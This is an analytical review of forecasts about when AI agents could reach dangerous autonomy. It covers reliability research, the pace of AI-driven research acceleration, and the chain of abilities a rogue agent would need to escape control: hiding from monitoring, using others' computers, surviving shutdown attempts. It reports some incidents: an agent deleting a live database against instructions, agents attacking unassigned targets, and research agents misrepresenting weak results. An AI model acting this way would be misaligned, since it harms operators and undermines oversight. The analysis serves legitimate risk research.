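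*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a more demanding definition. A commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a 50% chance of happening by 2050. Together, those answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

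*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* collects dates from several other forecasters. Its entries in the table below are approximate because the list is second-hand and gives the AI Impacts median as 2040 rather than 2047.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | AGI | By the end of 2026 | *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI, as human-level cognition | Within two to three years, as reported in 2026 | Kanchwala |
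| Users of Metaculus, a forecasting site | AGI | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* |
| Andrej Karpathy, AI researcher | AGI | About a decade away | *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI, by the panel's definition | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | AGI, by the panel's definition | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
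| Ajeya Cotra, METR | Unrecoverable loss of control | 0.5% by the end of 2026 | Cotra's January forecasts |
| Delphi participants | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | About 17% by September 2030 | Saeri and colleagues |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) by 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |

Hassabis's forecast for AGI and the median LEAP expert's are about twenty years apart. LEAP's stricter definition explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it. AGI forecasts are also not forecasts of dangerous autonomy. Someone could expect AGI in 2029 and think people will keep it under control, or expect a serious loss of control from systems that would never meet the LEAP definition because they are bad at law or accounting. Direct forecasts of loss of control are much rarer. Cotra's is unusually clear, and in the same set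 of forecasts she gave a 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all AI research and development by the end of 2026.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. They broadly agreed that agents would get better at coding and mathematics, and would gradually move from assisting AI developers to developing AI themselves. They disagreed about what would happen after that, and the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that progress would become explosive. Company researchers see unreleased systems and also have a stake in the technology, so the difference could reflect their better information or their wishful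 thinking.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible." They explained that agents reliably failed on longer tasks and often lost track of their progress or could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. At the time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. By November, the best models could finish some tasks that take a person a working week, and agents had completed projects as large as the Bun conversion with little supervision.

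The February judgement was out of date within months as a description of long software projects. It has held up better on loss of control, because that would also require an agent to evade oversight and survive attempts to shut it down, in much messier conditions than a software project. METR's judgement in the spring that rogue deployments would not be highly robust supports this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, still describes current capabilities as insufficient for a loss of control, but it relies on the February report for this, so it adds little new evidence.

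Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly agents would improve. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Naam's rough estimate for September 2026 was already 26.7 hours, and even a third of that would be more than eight hours.

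Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, as was Todd by his own account. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. But 18 months is a short record, and progress was unusually fast in that period, which favours whoever was most optimistic at the start. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of five kinds of expert forecast, takes a longer view and points in the same direction. It found that every group had brought its dates forward in recent years, and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

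Predictions of rapid autonomy have also failed. Of the 11 predictions in the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), five had come due by September, and only one, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected agents to join the workforce in 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90% of code by then, and Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of that year. The ledger's editors choose the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most.

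The two records are more consistent than they seem. By Todd's rule of thumb, a company leader's prediction for 2025 might come true in 2026, and by September 2026 OpenAI was describing agents that did some of its researchers' work. Altman's prediction therefore looks more early than wrong. Musk's date for AGI, by contrast, has moved to the end of 2026, and a forecast that keeps moving back a year is of little use for planning, even if it eventually comes true.

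Forecasts of AI test scores have been more accurate than forecasts about the wider world. In a survey of predictions for 2025, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI, according to the survey organisers' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project. These forecasters expected fast progress, and their median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

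Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Some people expect it later because they doubt that benchmark scores are a good measure of the ability to do real work, not because they expect the scores to rise slowly. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Evidence of how agents perform in ordinary jobs, over months and without much help, would do much more to settle that argument than another year of rising scores.

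## Why do some experts think dangerous autonomy is still distant?

The better-informed sceptics rely on existing evidence of how agents perform in ordinary jobs. They accept that agents are improving fast at coding and mathematics, but doubt that this will soon produce systems that people can't control, because agents are still erratic, organisations change slowly, and escaping control would be long and difficult. Others argue that language models lack something that more training of the same kind won't provide.

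### Reliability has improved less than capability

Suppose an airline's AI agent handles the same refund request five times, approving it three times and refusing it twice. The airline would be unwise to let that agent deal with customers unsupervised. Sceptics argue from cases like this that people will give important work only to agents they can rely on, and that an agent would also have to be reliable to carry out a long plan of its own. If reliability is improving slowly, the most dangerous kinds of autonomy should also arrive slowly, even if average test scores rise quickly.

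*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence that reliability is improving slowly. The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

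| Property | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied a lot for all models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the instructions | Failures and new formats made little difference to most models, but rewording still hurt many of them |
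| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became more accurate on average, but not always better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is | Recent models broke rules much less often; wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach |

Overall reliability, an average of the first three properties, rose moderately on τ-bench over two years of model releases and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of the average because averaging would hide a rare disaster.

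Their measure of consistent outcomes is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completes task $t$. A task that the agent always completes, or never completes, scores 1, and a task it completes half the time scores 0. Two agents could both succeed 60% of the time and get very different scores. If one always completes the same 60% of its tasks, it scores 1, and its owner can learn which jobs to give it. If the other has a 60% chance on every task, like the refund agent, it scores 0.04.

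Predictability also requires more than calibration. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those scores which results to check. On the GAIA benchmark, agents had not become noticeably better at telling their own successes from their failures, and some of the newest models had got worse.

These results are weaker evidence of slow progress than they first appear, because the scores are designed to separate reliability from accuracy. An agent that always completes the same half of its tasks gets a perfect score for consistency. One that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task gets only 0.64, though it fails a fifth as often. Agents could therefore have started making far fewer mistakes while their reliability scores barely moved. Rabanser and colleagues respond that reliability is redundant only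 when accuracy is close to perfect. That is true, but a business may care more about the number of failures than their pattern. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also no longer the best available.

More recent figures on guessing suggest that a model can have broad factual knowledge and still be unreliable. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second for accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Yet when the model could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining. In October, the same firm had reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because the rates vary so widely, frequent guessing is probably avoidable in language models, although a model can also lower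 its rate by declining more questions.

Unreliable agents can still be dangerous. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. That is a judgement about what people should deploy, and companies sometimes deploy such agents anyway. Unreliability caused harm in one of the paper's examples, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

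An unreliable system can still succeed if it makes many attempts. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attacks succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since copies of one model tend to fail in similar ways and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. But poor reliability protects much better against a long plan that has to work the first time than against accidents or easily repeated attacks.

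### Institutions may set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the best-known statement of the view that society will absorb AI gradually. The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It rejects the idea that AI is something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method, building applications with it, and getting people to adopt them. Each happens at its own speed, and in fields where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption trails the technology by decades. A model may be able to run part of a hospital long before any hospital lets it. On this view, permission limits autonomy, and institutions give permission slowly enough for people to find many of the problems along the way.

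The position has since become more definite about AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They disagree with company leaders who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and say that some of the industry's fiercest critics make the same assumption. They also disagree with people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

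Medicine is their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, and they want to know whether trials could safely become faster. This creates a tension in their position, because they expect change to be gradual since institutions are slow, yet they would like some of those institutions to speed up. They also want society to invest far more in resilience, so they might reply that people would choose these reforms deliberately and could pair them with better defences.

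The argument also depends on what Kapoor and colleagues call a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks that a computer can check and how well it does on open-ended ones. If that gap is real, agents could keep setting records in programming without being able to take over AI research, which many forecasts of explosive progress assume they will do.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit and open web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The study is part of a series called CRUX. *Open-World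 Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains the series' approach, which is to give an agent one long, realistic task and study its behaviour in detail.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the researchers had taken. But they abandoned these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems over dozens of rounds of revision, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of redesigning the research. The human reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, nearly all the same failures appeared.

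Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run the study. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the newest agents may not fail in the same way. Still, OpenAI's "automated research intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction, as one would expect if the chasm still existed in September.

A better reply is that AI research may speed up greatly even if agents lack good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving something measurable, such as the training of small language models. If much of AI progress comes from work like that, people could supply the judgement while agents do the rest. Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss the possibility, and STABL is meant partly to detect early signs that AI is automating AI research.

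### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Software is a demanding test of the claim that institutions hold back the effects of AI, because programmers adopted AI early and the tools are unusually good at their work. If people and organisations hold back those effects even in software, they will probably do so in hospitals and courts too.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few people in the comparison group would be using the same tools undetected. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

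| Output | Multiple of the level without these tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by 30%. The gains shrink further by the time software reaches the public. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them.

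Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak link" model, in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption that keeps the example simple), the output of one stage is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

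where $X$ is the work arriving from the previous stage and $H$ is human effort. Start with both equal to 1, so that $Y$ is also 1. Doubling $X$ raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of $X$ raises it by only 26%, because people can review and release only so much.

This supports the normal-technology view, with some limits. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly. Apps may go unused because customers have not found them yet. The model's ceiling disappears if AI takes over the human part of each stage.

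*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows this starting to happen at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests completed per engineer. Output among the 802 developers studied showed almost no change when the goal was set. It rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, then kept growing with experience. The company reached its goal in the tenth month, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise.

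People did need time to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but ten months is far less than a decade. Review changed fastest. The load on each human reviewer doubled, and within months of the order, automated reviews covered more of the code than human ones. The slow stage in Demirer and colleagues' model is also the stage where a person checks the AI's work, so a company that removes the bottleneck may remove a safeguard too.

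Some dangers don't have to pass through these stages. An agent attacking a computer network, unlike a new app, doesn't need customers before it affects anyone. The most capable agents also start work inside AI companies, which adopt their own tools quickly. The institutional argument is therefore persuasive about power grids and hospitals, but much less so about cyberattacks or the companies that build the models. Even for power grids, its supporters don't rely on institutions to be cautious voluntarily. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint piece with people who expect much faster change, Kapoor (2025) expects AI to remain unsuitable for uses that demand very high reliability until at least 2029, but still recommends preventing it from controlling critical systems autonomously.

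### Escaping control would take many abilities at once

Even a reliable agent with broad permissions is still under control if people can stop it. If several agents inside an AI company began running without permission, they would have to hide from monitoring, use computers that someone else owns and pays for, survive crashes and password changes, and recover whenever staff closed a security gap to keep going. Staff could still stop agents that were easy to find, however well those agents wrote code.

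A chain of requirements like this can make the overall chance of success low even when each step is fairly easy. Agents with an 80% chance of success at each of eight steps would complete all eight about 17% of the time. Defenders make success harder still, because they can change the conditions after every failure. In a typical software test, nobody is trying to stop the agent, so a long time horizon on such tests is weak evidence of how it would cope with an opponent.

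The CRUX experiment offers some indirect evidence for this view, because it also measured whether agents could manage a project over several days. The agents spent less than half their budget for model use and finished with hours to spare, although their papers fell short of their own standards. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also drifted from explicit instructions about how to divide their time and how long the paper could be. Agents with these weaknesses would struggle to outlast a competent security team.

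The multiplication treats the steps as independent, though, and they probably aren't. Whatever makes a model better at planning is likely to make it better at recovering from errors and getting around monitoring too, so its chances at several steps could rise together. Agents can also fix their mistakes. If those in the example noticed and fixed half of their failures, their chance of completing each step would rise from 80% to 90%, and of completing all eight from 17% to 43%. A person who wanted the operation to succeed could also help with the steps the agents found hardest.

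This argument depends as much on the strength of the defenders as on the capability of the agents. A company whose reviewers already have twice as much code to check is not an ideal defender, though defenders can use AI too. In the spring, METR expected possible rogue deployments to become much more robust within months, so the argument is a good reason to think a lasting escape was unlikely in early 2026, but a much weaker reason to think one is many years away. It also gives little reason to dismiss the risk of gradual dependence on AI, which doesn't require any system to defeat its defenders.

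### Language models may lack an essential ingredient

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and later left Meta to co-found AMI Labs. He argues that a system needs a world model to act competently. Such a model predicts the results of the system's possible actions, and in his view, training on text can't produce an adequate one. In a lecture described by Brown University (2026), he called the expectation that large language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

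Yann LeCun's best evidence comes from the physical world. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), citing The Korea Herald, reports a talk he gave in Seoul in October. He pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions. He accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, but said this was because the sequences in those subjects are predictable. Most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

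Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he lists what future systems need: world models learned from the senses, consistent memory, planning, reasoning, and control built into the design. The claim that agents lack planning and reasoning is now out of date, since they can convert a program of half a million lines and write out a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The evidence on memory is more mixed, because compaction lets agents work for a long time but can also delete an important instruction.

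LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better, though he overstates it. At a conference in July, he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video and industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. Artificial Analysis has since published early results from a robotics test of how well models understand physical situations and decide what to do in them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75 and GPT-6.2 Astra 79, and the firm is already adding harder tasks. These scores suggest that "completely useless" is too strong, but they don't show that the models could run a household robot or drive a car.

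The strongest objection is that an AI system may not need this ingredient to be dangerous. Breaking into computers and improving AI software are both largely programming, and LeCun agrees that language models excel at programming. An agent that cannot drive a car could still do serious damage on a network. Physical skill would matter more if a system had to keep its own power and hardware running against human opposition, so LeCun's argument does count against the most extreme scenarios.

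Researchers could also soon develop an ingredient that AI lacks today. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, which LeCun wants because a system could use them to plan. If he succeeds, more capable autonomy could arrive sooner. The money also gives him a stake in the claim that language models are a dead end, just as their developers have a stake in the opposite claim.

His last requirement, control by design, is more worrying than reassuring. He argues that developers can make language models safe only by fine-tuning them (training them further after the main run), and Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026) reports that he called agents built on such models "a recipe for disaster". Yet he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that this year's incidents don't worry him, because better oversight and better sandboxes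 would have prevented them. AI companies are responsible for preventing the next ones, and he said in the same interview that many of them lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

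## Why do others think it is months or a few years away?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, draws the opposite conclusion from this year's incidents. He and others who expect dangerous autonomy within months or a few years give three reasons. Agents' time horizons have been doubling every few months. AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. Agents have already attacked computers that nobody told them to attack, so more capable agents could do far more damage.

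### How soon could agents do a month's work?

In February 2026 the longest 50% time horizon was about 12 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. If the trend continues, the number of months needed to get from a horizon of $h_0$ to one of $h_1$ is

$$m = d \log_2\frac{h_1}{h_0}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings, which is 15 months if each takes four months, as in recent years, and 27 months if each takes seven, as in METR's original estimate. The table repeats the calculation for 80% success and for newer figures.

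| Starting point | Doublings needed | Four-month doubling | Seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50%, February 2026 | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| 1.5 hours at 80%, February 2026 | 6.8 | 27 months (May 2028) | 48 months (February 2030) |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | 5.8 | 23 months (April 2028) | 40 months (September 2029) |
| About 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | 2.1 | 8 months (July 2027) | 14 months (January 2028) |

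The trend has continued so far. Doubling every four months from February would have given a 50% horizon of 57 hours by November, and doubling every seven months would have given 29 hours. The reported figure, about a working week, is between the two. This is only a loose check, because METR has changed its tasks since February and "a week" is a round number.

Progress could also get faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point. An agent that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need few new skills to keep going for several months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon would reach a working month after 13 months, instead of 15 at a constant doubling time. But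 all the doublings together would take only 40 months, so on paper the horizon would become infinite in mid-2029. That date shouldn't be taken literally, but it shows how much a long forecast depends on a small change in the assumed curve.

There is also reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method can speed up progress while developers are scaling it up, but scaling gets harder once the method takes up a large share of their computing budget.

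The bigger problem is that METR's tasks are nearly all software problems that a computer can check. Even in software, work that passes automated tests may not be good enough to use. METR's *Notes* describe a study of changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench, a popular benchmark built from real bug reports. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

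OpenAI's internal figures for November imply a shorter starting 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real research, so agents would need 5.8 more doublings to reach a working month. That would take until October 2028 at four months per doubling and until spring 2030 at seven. The calculation assumes that performance on real work improves as quickly as performance on tests, which nobody has established.

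For most office work, the trend therefore seems to point to a few years rather than a few months. Programming is different, and two of the main routes to danger, hacking and AI research, consist largely of programming. The trend is a better guide to when an agent could do those than to when one could run an accounts department.

### How AI could speed up its own development

AI research is a cycle. A researcher has an idea for training models more efficiently, writes the code, tries it on a small model, interprets the result and, if the idea works, uses it in the next large model. Agents now write much of the code and run many of the experiments. If this produces a better model sooner, that model can speed up the next round. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors.

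Whether the cycle keeps accelerating depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose one set of improvements takes a year, and the resulting models double the speed of research. If the next set requires 50% more work, it takes nine months and progress accelerates. If it requires three times as much work, it takes 18 months and progress slows down.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, has unusually detailed figures on how far this has gone.

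| Measure | Earlier | Spring 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80% | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 times the 2024 level | 8 times | Anthropic thinks it almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, six months before | 76% | A Claude model judged success |
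| Speed-up achieved on code that trains a small model | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times | Depends on how slow the original code was |
| Better next step than a researcher who was about to take a detour | 51%, November 2025 | 64% | Covers only moments when the researcher chose badly |

The last row matters most, because agents have been weakest at deciding what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher set off in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the tested model's proposal or the researcher's was better.

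On another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so a score of 64% on these questions doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than Anthropic's staff. The improvement between models is more informative, since they all faced the same questions. But it was measured on single decisions, and a research project consists of a long series of them.

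Anthropic also let a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had a measurable target, unlike those in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

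Anthropic thinks research could speed up greatly even if people still have to supply the judgement, because breakthrough ideas arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest part of the process would eventually limit the speedup. If people still chose the directions, and that was 10% of the work, research could go at most ten times as fast, even if agents did the rest instantly. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because its agents write code faster than people can review it.

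### How much faster is research going?

It is hard to tell from any of these figures how fast progress is. In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate that they produced four times as much with its newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in a risk report, provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In July, METR (2026) pointed out that most benchmarks of AI research either lack a human comparison or use one of at most 40 hours, and that agents might solve textbook problems without being able to improve methods that experts have already refined.

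Thomas Kwa of METR argued that if engineers merge eight times as much code as before, coding agents have plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. Code is only an input to research, and a reader who commented on his argument had seen a team test many more product ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.

METR later had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data and interviews with staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most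 of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR also acknowledged that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret much of it.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this estimate would imply. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, then the methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Let $c$ be the rate of progress from computing power, $s$ the rate from better methods, and $x$ the required speed-up in methods. Then

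$$c + xs = 2(c + s), \quad \text{so} \quad x = 2 + \frac{c}{s}$$

Cotra estimates that $x$ is between 2.5 and 3 if computing power contributes 50% to 100% as much as methods do. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better methods in turn require experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the rate of discovery $R$ depends equally on researchers' labour $L$ and the computing power available for experiments $E$:

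$$R = \sqrt{L \times E}$$

If $E$ stays fixed, doubling $R$ takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy improvements sooner when they work faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies their labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. The two figures are surprisingly close, although both are rough.

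A lot depends on that square root, which allows extra labour to make up for scarce computing power without limit, so a hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress. In the weak-link formula that Demirer and colleagues used for software, with equal weights, even unlimited labour would raise output by only 26%. If AI research followed that formula, AI could not have doubled Anthropic's progress by replacing labour alone. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

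The acceleration may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread of short posts begun in 2024, compares OpenAI and Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when agents were still too weak to help much and the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's published data also fit a one-off jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

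Cotra reports that METR thinks several things may have started the acceleration, but AI is probably the main reason it has continued. The reasons for this view are redacted. The public evidence makes it likely that Anthropic sped up substantially, but it doesn't establish how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Forecasts based on this evidence differ widely. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. In February, Kwa estimated with a simple model that AI research would be 99% automated by around 2032. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely and that it is probably heading for substantial automation, with people still choosing the direction. The one-year forecast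 holds only if research stays about as easy, or computing power matters little, for several more rounds of improvement. METR's data cover only about one year of faster progress, which is too short to test that.

### OpenAI's training record

In November OpenAI published evidence of a different kind, which does not depend on surveys or lines of code. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining, and developers measure how well they do this on text they have not seen. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the word or word fragment that actually comes next, the pretraining loss over $N$ of them is

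$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to an average probability of 37% for the right answer (using the geometric mean), and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should share this measure, also called log-perplexity, and use it in common safety standards. He thinks much of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

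Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined loss figures for OpenAI's models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the range Pachocki names would take about three to four years at the old rate but five or six months at the new one.

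AI may not have caused the faster fall. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply a backlog of ideas and unused computing power in quick succession. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation fits the timing of the break well, and the loss data alone can't rule it out. If it is right, progress should slow again when the backlog runs out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also raises doubts about the measurement, saying that the sample was small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into fragments.

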